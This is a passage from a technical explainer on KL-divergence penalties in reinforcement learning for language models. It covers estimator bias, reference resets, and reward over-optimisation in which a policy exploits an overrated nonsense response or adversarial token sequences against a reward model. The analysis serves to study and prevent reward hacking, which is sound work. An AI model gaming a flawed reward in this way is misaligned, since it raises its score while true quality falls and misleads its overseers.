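These results treat the whole response as a single action, whereas code usually computes an estimate at each token and sums them. With k1 in the reward, the results still hold because each token's weight includes the log-ratios of later tokens.

When the KL term is written as a sum of token losses, differentiating the loss for one token gives the gradient of the divergence at that position, with the preceding text held fixed. This leaves out each token's effect on the tokens that follow, and therefore on the divergence at later positions.

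When the toy model has separate logits for each token, the policy first chooses A's token with probability 0.3 or the token that B and C share with probability 0.7. The divergence at this position is 0.184. If the policy chooses the shared token, the divergence at the second position is 0.076. The true KL gradient for the shared token's logit is 0.279, but a token-level k2 loss gives 0.263 because it omits the first token's effect on the later divergence. That effect contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.076 ≈ 0.016.

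The gap is small here because only one token follows. In a 500-token response with a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, about 5 nats of divergence come after the first token, and a token-level loss ignores the first token's influence on all of it. The proof that k2 in the loss is correct therefore applies to code that squares the log-ratio of the whole response, but not to code that sums the squared log-ratios of individual tokens.

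Token-level k3 follows the gradient of the forward KL at each position, but the preceding text comes from the policy instead of the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the sum of these gradients over positions is not even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

### Tests with a known answer

Tang and Munos checked the formulas on a problem with 100 possible responses, small enough to compute the true gradient. They used four samples per update and repeated each experiment 100 times. When the only goal was to reduce the KL divergence, k1 in the loss increased the divergence, probably because the updates were pure noise. k3 in the loss reduced it, though more slowly than the correct estimate.

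They then added rewards and measured the distance from the optimal policy. With the correct estimate, this distance shrank as the sample size grew. With k3 in the loss, it stopped shrinking however many samples they used, while the distance to the forward-KL optimum kept falling, so these runs were converging to that policy instead.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran a similar check on a two-parameter model that generates sequences of zeros and ones. Over 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward had a gradient bias near zero, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

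### Results on language models

With real models, the differences depend heavily on how far the policy moves from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and plotted reward against KL divergence. With k1 in the loss, the policy diverged most for a given reward, as one would expect without a working penalty. k3 in the loss and the correct estimate gave nearly the same curve at β = 0.001 and at other values of β. They attribute this to the forward and reverse KL being almost equal when the policy is close to the reference.

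The difference was clear in a distillation experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference, starting far from it. Token-level k3 in the loss did little to reduce the divergence. A correct token-level gradient reduced it, and including each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster. Adding baselines and dropping earlier tokens' log-ratios each helped further. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, also distinguishes the biased gradient of k3 from the unbiased gradient of k2.

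Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 7,300 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt and fully on-policy updates. β was 0.5, far higher than in most reasoning work. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| KL term | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
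| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

On mathematics, k1 in the loss performed about the same as no penalty. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the policy also drifted further from the reference late in training with k1 than with no KL term, which fits the idea that k1 adds only noise. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made rewards less variable, so Liu and colleagues recommend it. But k3 scored slightly higher in all four columns. The penalty was strong enough to hold back learning, which gave k3's weaker penalty an advantage. Tuning β separately for each estimate so that both reached the same divergence would have made the comparison more informative.

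Shah and colleagues provide the most extensive comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with a leave-one-out baseline, five responses per prompt, and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Training went as follows:

| Estimate and placement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β with Qwen, and at all but 0.1 with Llama |
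| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |

They then compared the two stable versions on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging over three seeds. At β = 0.05, the relative gains in accuracy from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
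| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These are percentages of the lower score, not percentage points. The correct gradient did better in all four cases, but whether the gain was larger inside or outside the training domain depended on the model, so the results don't show that it helps more outside.

They also don't prove that bias in the gradient caused the difference. Accuracy rose as β fell for both versions, and two penalties with the same β can differ in strength. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy of the policies and found that neither explained the gap. Tang and Munos found almost no difference between the same two penalties at equal divergence, but they measured training reward, not accuracy on other tasks.

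The most convincing evidence for the role of bias comes from a smaller experiment in which Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss. This supplies the missing half of k3's gradient. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1, this version beat k3 in the loss alone and gave the best results on the science questions, while k1 in the reward was best on mathematics. The experiment used one model and 150 training steps, so it needs repeating at a larger scale.

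### The case for k3 in the loss

k3 in the loss is still a real penalty. It pulls the policy towards the reference from either side, and the pull disappears only when the two match. Shah and colleagues suggest this as the reason for its stability, since at each token it minimises a forward KL. The forward KL also penalises a policy heavily for abandoning things that the reference does, which may be desirable when the aim is to preserve existing abilities.

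The penalty's weak pull on responses that have become much more common can also be useful. Because the weight never exceeds 1, the penalty interferes less with a good answer that the reference rarely gave. Liu and colleagues accept that a milder constraint late in training may have practical benefits. A team that tunes β by trial and error and keeps the policy close to the reference may have little reason to switch.

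Such a team can no longer rely on the theory of the stated objective. The formula for π* no longer describes the target, and a β taken from a run with the correct penalty has a different meaning. The penalty can also become very large for tokens that the policy has nearly stopped producing, because 1 − u has no lower limit. The problem grows if code applies k3 to whole responses, where u is a product over all the tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) had to work with whole responses, because diffusion language models do not generate text from left to right. It rejected k3 because of this problem, and in a comparison on Sudoku k2 gave stable training.

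Putting k3 in the loss has little benefit for a team that wants the reverse KL. Putting k1 in the reward takes no more compute, and code with a separate KL loss can use k2. According to Liu and colleagues, REINFORCE++ and the open-source training library OpenRLHF both use k2.

### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

All three estimates use only the probability of the token that the policy sampled. But both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so code can compute the exact divergence there, given the text so far. Amini and colleagues add up these values along each sampled response.

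This is an example of Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces an estimate with its average given part of the data. The new estimate has the same mean, and its variance is never higher. Here, the average is taken over the next token, holding the sampled text before it fixed.

For the toy prompt, the exact divergence at the first position is 0.184, which is the whole estimate for response A. For responses B and C, the second position adds 0.076, for a total of 0.259. The average is again 0.237, but the variance is only 0.0012, about 400 times lower than with k1. The reduction is much smaller for real responses, because most of their variation comes from the text itself. In the GPT-2 experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, roughly the same reduction as from doubling the number of samples. Amini and colleagues also tried the best possible multiplier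 for k3's extra term, u − 1, but this barely improved on k1.

The extra computing time is small because the models already calculate the full distributions. But the code has to keep or process two probabilities for every vocabulary token at each position, instead of two for the sampled token alone.

The gradient again needs care. Write D_n for the exact divergence at position n, and s_t for the score of token t. The correct estimate is

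Σ_n [∇D_n + D_n × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n₋₁)]

Differentiating the exact divergences gives only the ∇D_n terms of the gradient. It leaves out the effect of earlier tokens on later positions, which token-level losses also omit. Using exact sums over the vocabulary reduces noise but does not recover this effect.

In five training runs on the film-review task, rewards and divergences varied much less with this estimate than with k1. Amini and colleagues then trained 18 models with each estimate, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. The new estimate produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, and 95% of such models with a divergence below 5. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the task is simple, so the size of the benefit for long reasoning is uncertain.

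### Correcting for responses from an older policy

When responses come from an older policy, π_old, each term must be multiplied by the importance ratio w = π_θ/π_old. If the KL penalty is in the reward, it gets this correction automatically, because PPO and similar algorithms multiply the whole advantage by w. If the penalty is in the loss, programmers have to add the ratio themselves, and Liu and colleagues report that GRPO code commonly leaves it out.

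DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies each token's k3 by w and differentiates the product. Both factors depend on θ, and the product rule gives

∇(w k3) = w (k3 + 1 − u) s = w k1 s

The two terms in u cancel and leave the correct weight, k1. The correction therefore adjusts for old samples and also supplies the half of the gradient that k3 in the loss normally lacks. It does this even in the first update after sampling, when π_θ equals π_old and every w is 1, because the derivative of w is not zero. Since π_old is fixed, all the dependence on θ is now inside the formula, so differentiating the formula gives the full gradient.

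To see the size of the effect, let the reference generate the toy responses while the policy is already at (0.3, 0.4, 0.3):

| KL term in the loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k2, no ratio | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| k3, no ratio | −0.46 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| k3 times the ratio, with the ratio held constant | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| k3 times the ratio, with both differentiated | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

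Only the last row matches the true KL gradient. Without the ratio, even k2 gives the wrong gradient. Holding the ratio constant corrects the sampling but leaves the forward KL in place. Liu and colleagues propose converting the loss into its equivalent weight on the score, then applying the ratio and PPO's clipping to that weight, as for a reward. Applied to k2 without clipping, this also gives w k1 s.

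*DeepSeek-V3.2* presents the change mainly as a way to stabilise training. With ordinary k3, tokens that the policy produces far less often than the reference does get enormous weights, and the resulting noisy updates gradually worsen the model's samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the correction alongside three other stabilising measures, so the model's strong results are not evidence for this one in particular.

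The correction is also applied to each token separately, so it still does not account for the token's effect on later positions or for how often the older policy reaches the preceding text. Amini and colleagues give a version that uses the ratio for the whole response, which fixes both problems but can be very noisy.

Uncorrected penalties may still be good enough in practice. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with β = 0.005 and responses from much older copies of the policy. All four combinations of estimate and placement have biased gradients in this setting, but training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test.

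## When to keep, reset or drop the reference model

Estimating the KL gradient correctly matters only if the KL penalty is worth having. In RLHF, the penalty is mainly there to prevent reward over-optimisation, where the policy raises the learned reward while the true quality of its responses falls.

### Reward over-optimisation

To see it in the toy example, add a fourth response, D, which is a string of nonsense. The reference produces D once in a million samples, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 3. D is really worth 0, while the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C are accurate. The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

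| β | KL from reference | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00001 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 2.19 | 0.001 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 0.18 | 2.18 | 1.64 |
| 0.067 | 13.34 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.06 |

The learned reward rises in every row. The true value nearly reaches 2, then falls sharply because D becomes more likely than C once β drops below 0.087.

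Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label training data for smaller proxy reward models, then trained policies against the proxies. Proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while gold reward peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, gold reward roughly followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from that starting point and a and b are fitted constants.

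They also tested the KL penalty and found that it raised the proxy reward the policy reached at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold reward there. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping the run early, although they cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. The penalty still has a practical advantage, because a policy at its penalised optimum stays there, whereas early stopping requires someone to notice when true quality peaks, which nobody can observe directly in a real run.

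In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that staying near a reference suppresses useful improvements and does not specify what the policy should optimise. Their method assumes that the reward model's errors on a prompt add up to at most δ. It minimises the worst-case regret, which is the policy's shortfall against the best policy for the same set of true rewards. In the example with A, B and C, the resulting policy always chooses C when δ is below 1. The probabilities of A, B and C are (0, 0.25, 0.75) at δ = 2 and (0.23, 0.33, 0.43) at δ = 10.

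The method adds a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses and has no KL penalty, though KL still helps set δ. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. An older robust method, which guards against the lowest possible reward rather than the largest regret, reached 0.79. These are peak values, so they don't show how well each method does when the best stopping point is unknown.

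### Why a small KL divergence is not a guarantee

The error in D's reward was modest. Suppose the reward model gives D a reward of 1,000 instead of 3. A policy that produces D 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference has a divergence of

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.082 nats

and its average learned reward is about 10 higher. For comparison, the KL targets of Ziegler and colleagues were 6 and 10 nats. To keep D less likely than the other responses combined, β would have to exceed about 1,000/log(1,000,000) = 72. At that price, the policy has almost no incentive to prefer C to A.

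Raising a response's probability from p to a much larger q adds about q log(q/p) nats to the KL divergence and q times the response's reward to the expected reward. The KL divergence per unit of probability grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. If rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that they grow faster than log(1/p) as responses get rarer, the policy gains more reward per nat by choosing rarer responses. The next table shows how much expected reward a policy can gain by using 0.1 nats on a single response. The response's reward is log(1/p) in the borderline case and the square of that in the heavy-tailed case.

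| Reference probability p | Policy's probability | Gain, borderline case | Gain, heavy-tailed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.47% | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 0.21% | 0.11 | 6.4 |
| 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.10% | 0.11 | 11.9 |

Responses of a few hundred tokens often have probabilities this small.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an arbitrarily high average reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the result. The table shows how this can happen with no real improvement. The policy produces the overrated response less and less often, so nearly all its responses are of the same quality as the reference policy's.

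The penalty can still limit the damage from a flawed reward. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K nats moves at most √(K/2) of the total probability from some responses to others. At 0.082 nats this is about 20%, so if true values lie between 0 and 2, the average cannot fall by more than 0.41. In the example, only 1% of the probability moved. Above 2 nats, where many RLHF runs end up, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Even within the KL budget, the penalty does not correct the errors in the reward, so a higher score is no evidence of a better policy.

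Training also has to sample the overrated response, D, before it can reinforce it. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 responses each would sample D about once. Without normalisation, that one sample would dominate its update. The original GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which caps the advantage of a single outlier among k responses at √(k − 1), or 2.6 for a group of eight.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. At order 2 it is

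log Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y)

The policy that produces D 1% of the time has a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, compared with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats. With a Rényi budget of 0.082, D's probability could not exceed about 0.03%, and the gain in learned reward would be 0.3 instead of 10. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. Their bound does not shrink to zero with the budget, so it can't be used to predict how much the reward will rise.

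The optimal policy also changes. At order 2, it multiplies each response's reference probability by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, so probability grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. Responses with rewards below the threshold get zero probability.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. However, every run used β = 1, and for any two policies the Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a KL run with a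 higher β would have helped test.

In a second experiment, the policy searched for token sequences that exploit a reward model with 8 billion parameters. This produced heavy tails without changing the rewards, and the results followed the same pattern. The evaluator was a much smaller and older reward model, so its scores are weaker evidence of true quality.

### The case for dropping the penalty

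The KL penalty now plays a smaller role because automatic checks are harder to exploit than reward models, as Lambert notes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. DAPO has no KL term, and neither does Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source recipe from 2025 that trains a base model with PPO. *DAPO* argues that a policy learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

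An experiment by Mittal and colleagues shows how much depends on the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a penalty on two different rewards and tested it on Math-500, a set of competition problems:

| Reward | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of the final answer | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Log-probability of the response under the starting model | 63.5% | 19.6% |

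The second reward favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the log-probability. The policy could therefore score well without solving the problem. With the automatic check, the policy had to solve the problem to score well, and training for 500 steps without a KL penalty did not visibly reduce accuracy.

Mittal and colleagues also varied β with the automatic check, and lower values gave better and more stable results. But their reference in those runs was a sharpened version of the starting model, and training towards that target alone was unstable, so the result is weaker evidence about an ordinary reference.

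Developers of models that use tools over many turns have also dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5, a 2026 open-weight model, was trained without it to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final version omitted it.

### The case for keeping it

Forgetting is one reason to be cautious about dropping the KL penalty. According to Lambert, *RL's Razor* (2026) found that the loss of old skills closely followed the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task (R² = 0.96). It also found that, among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy training tends to find ones close to the starting model even without a KL term, which makes dropping the penalty somewhat less worrying. In a visual navigation experiment Lambert also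 describes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under changed rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

This natural restraint has limits when a method strongly favours high rewards. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's model of an old and a new skill, such a method can move all the probability to whichever skill earns more if the pull towards the reference is too weak. The optimal policy for the usual objective behaves similarly at a small β, where even a modest gap in reward outweighs the reference.

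A KL penalty also only partly prevents forgetting, because it measures divergence only on the training prompts. If those prompts are mathematics problems, the penalty does not directly penalise changes in how the model writes letters. Protecting such skills requires training data that includes them in some form, such as the data used for the pretraining term in InstructGPT.

The penalty also helps preserve variety, though not at the very small values of β common in training for reasoning. A third reason to keep it is that it can help stabilise training on stale data (responses from older copies of the policy), as Shah and colleagues found.

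When the data is stale, however, the starting model may be the wrong reference. Lambert argues that in long tasks with tools, the main danger is now drift from the policy that generated the responses. In TMax, instability grew in tasks of more than ten turns and was absent in those under five. Newer methods limit this drift directly and need no frozen copy of the original model. DPPO, for example, estimates how far the current policy has moved from the sampling policy at each token and leaves out tokens where the gap is too large.

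### How the best response can disappear while reward rises

A result from November 2026 suggests another problem with a fixed reference. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, the central quantity is coverage: the number of samples needed on average to see a best response. In the original toy example, the reference produces C a tenth of the time, so its coverage is 10, and lower is better. (This is not the group behind DVPO.)

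The theorem concerns a single prompt and a policy that has to come within ε of the highest reward and stay there. The best response has a reward of 1, the runner-up has 1 − 3ε, and about 1/ε other responses have 0. The starting model produces the best response one time in six and the runner-up one time in three. REINFORCE then follows the exact gradient, with any β or with no penalty. Before it succeeds, the probability of the best response must fall below

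7 exp(−1/(4√ε))

and average reward rises throughout this decline.

The bound is exponential in 1/√ε, so it matters only when the target is strict. At ε = 0.01 it adds no constraint, because the formula gives a value above one in six, roughly the best response's starting probability. At ε = 0.001 that probability must fall below about 1 in 390, and training takes at least 680 steps at the highest learning rate the theorem allows. At ε = 0.0001 the figures are 1 in 10 billion and 57 billion steps. Sampling from the starting model would still find the best response in about six attempts.

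Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a milder example, in which the runner-up has a reward of 0.8 and there are 100 worthless responses. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives:

| | Best response | Runner-up | Worthless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability before | 6.25% | 33.33% | 60.42% in total |
| Change in logit | +0.042 | +0.157 | −0.002 each |
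| Probability after | 6.16% | 36.86% | 56.98% in total |

Average reward rises from 0.329 to 0.356, but the best response becomes slightly less likely. The gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage. The best response has the larger advantage, 0.67 against 0.47, but the runner-up is more than five times as likely, so its logit grows nearly four times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to one, the runner-up's gain lowers the best response's probability despite the small increase in its logit. A better baseline would not help, because the gradient here has no noise.

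### Why a weak penalty acts too late

At the first step, the policy equals the reference, so the KL penalty has no effect on the gradient. Later, the policy gives the best response a lower probability than the reference does, so the penalty favours that response, but the effect is small.

First, β has to be small. A strong penalty would keep the policy too far from the highest reward, and in the theorem's example β cannot exceed about 2.2ε. Second, the gradient for a response's logit includes that response's own probability as a factor. Suppose that in the milder example the policy now produces the runner-up 98% of the time and the best response 0.625% of the time, a tenth of its original rate. At β = 0.042, the penalty raises the gradient for the best response's logit from 0.0013 to 0.0022, compared with a gradient of 0.042 at the start of training. By the time the penalty matters, the best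 response is so rare that recovery takes thousands of steps.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and they may not be typical. The prompts, rewards and starting probabilities are chosen to make the effect severe. The policy has a separate logit for every response, so learning one response doesn't help it learn others, whereas in a real network a gain on one solution often carries over to similar ones. The update is plain gradient ascent with a fixed learning rate of at most 0.2, whereas the Adam optimiser rescales small gradients. The requirement to stay within ε of the best possible reward is also much stricter than most training runs need.

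The use of exact gradients, however, makes the result more worrying. With sampled responses, a batch that misses the best response gives no direct signal to raise its probability, and most batches miss a rare response.

### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty and periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. If π_t is the policy after t rounds, the target of the next round is

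π_t₊₁(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Each target is close to the current policy, so the best response never has to become rare on the way. If every round reaches its target exactly, the exponents add up:

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/β)

If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, t rounds of exact optimisation give the optimum for the original reference with β divided by t. Ten such rounds at β = 1 therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, but reach it more safely. The probability of the best response rises at every round, and for a single prompt the shortfall in reward after t rounds is at most β log(coverage)/t.

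In the milder example, REINFORCE with β = 0.042 and a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. With β = 1.28, it took 2,911 steps when resetting the reference every 100 steps and 520 when resetting it every 10. Without resets, the optimum for β = 1.28 has an average reward of only 0.47.

Real training only approximates each target. Huang and colleagues prove that slightly weaker guarantees still hold if each round ends close enough to its target. For most prompts, a best response then stays at least half as likely as under the starting model. But the tolerance is small, about five millionths of a nat per round with a coverage of 10 and ten rounds. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch.

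Their full guarantees for PPO-like methods also assume that the policy learns only a linear layer on fixed features, that the reward is linear in the same features, and that each response is a single action. So the theory gives a good reason to try resets, but it doesn't determine how often to reset a real model.

### Resets and moving averages in practice

Some developers were already resetting the reference, and Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's GRPO training and *ProRL* (2025), a recipe for long runs of reinforcement learning. *ProRL* resets the reference because the penalty for moving away from a fixed one could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates. *DARA* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also updates the reference periodically, to train models that divide an advertising budget over time. DARA earned more for advertisers than earlier methods did, but it also splits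 the task between two models, so its overall lead does not isolate the effect of resets.

Kimi K1.5 and K2 build resets into a squared loss. The loss rests on the earlier identity for the optimal policy, with π_t in place of π_ref:

β log(π(y)/π_t(y)) = r(y) − β log Z

and training fits the left side to the reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward. Unlike in REINFORCE, the choice of baseline changes the target. For the toy prompt at β = 1, β log Z is 0.7675 and the average reward is 0.5. With 0.5 as the baseline, an exact fit would need probabilities of 0.36, 0.49 and 0.45, which add up to 1.31. The best available fit is a compromise that stays closer to π_t. Huang and colleagues show that a larger β keeps this error small. Lambert lists Kimi's recent recipes as having no reference policy, which is true of the original model, but in K2 the log-ratio to the latest policy still acts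 as an implicit penalty.

A moving average replaces occasional jumps with a gradual change. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference:

θ_ref ← ρ θ_ref + (1 − ρ) θ

With ρ = 0.99, a moving-average reference moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each step. If the policy has one logit per response and stays at its penalised optimum, the reference's logits gain r/β every 100 steps, the same as with a hard reset every 100 steps. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves instead of how far it can go. A moving-average reference needs more numerical precision than a frozen one, because in 16-bit arithmetic a 1% step towards a slightly changed weight can be too small to change the stored value.

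### What resets give up

With a fixed reference, the penalty depends on the total distance from the original model. After a reset, it depends only on the distance since the last one. For the toy prompt without D, exact rounds at β = 1 give:

| Rounds | Probability of C | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
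| 3 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 1.69 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.0001 | 2.30 |

Someone who logs only the KL to the current reference would see it fall towards zero while the total drift keeps growing. They could not reconstruct the total from the log, because the divergences of successive rounds do not add up to it.

This is harmless if the reward is right, but if the reward is wrong, resets remove the protection the penalty was meant to provide. If D is back in the example with a mistaken reward of 3, a fixed reference at β = 1 keeps D to about one sample in 100,000. Five rounds with resets give the same policy as β = 0.2, and true value is still rising. The policy produces D 18% of the time after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen. In Huang and colleagues' guarantees, the best response is the one with the highest reward, so in this case they imply that training will find D.

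Resetting the reference also weakens the protection of old skills. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that a method that reweights a frozen reference can preserve an old skill only to the extent that the reference still has it. If the policy has already lost half of its probability on that skill, a reset makes the lower probability the new starting point.

Resets work best with rewards that remain reliable far from the original model, such as a sound automatic check. With a learned reward model, it is safer to keep the reference fixed or limit the number of resets. A team can also keep the original model and occasionally measure the policy's total divergence from it on a sample of prompts. This takes little compute because it is not needed at every step, and the team can use the result to decide when to stop training. Divergence from the current reference cannot be used this way because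 it leaves out any drift before the last reset.
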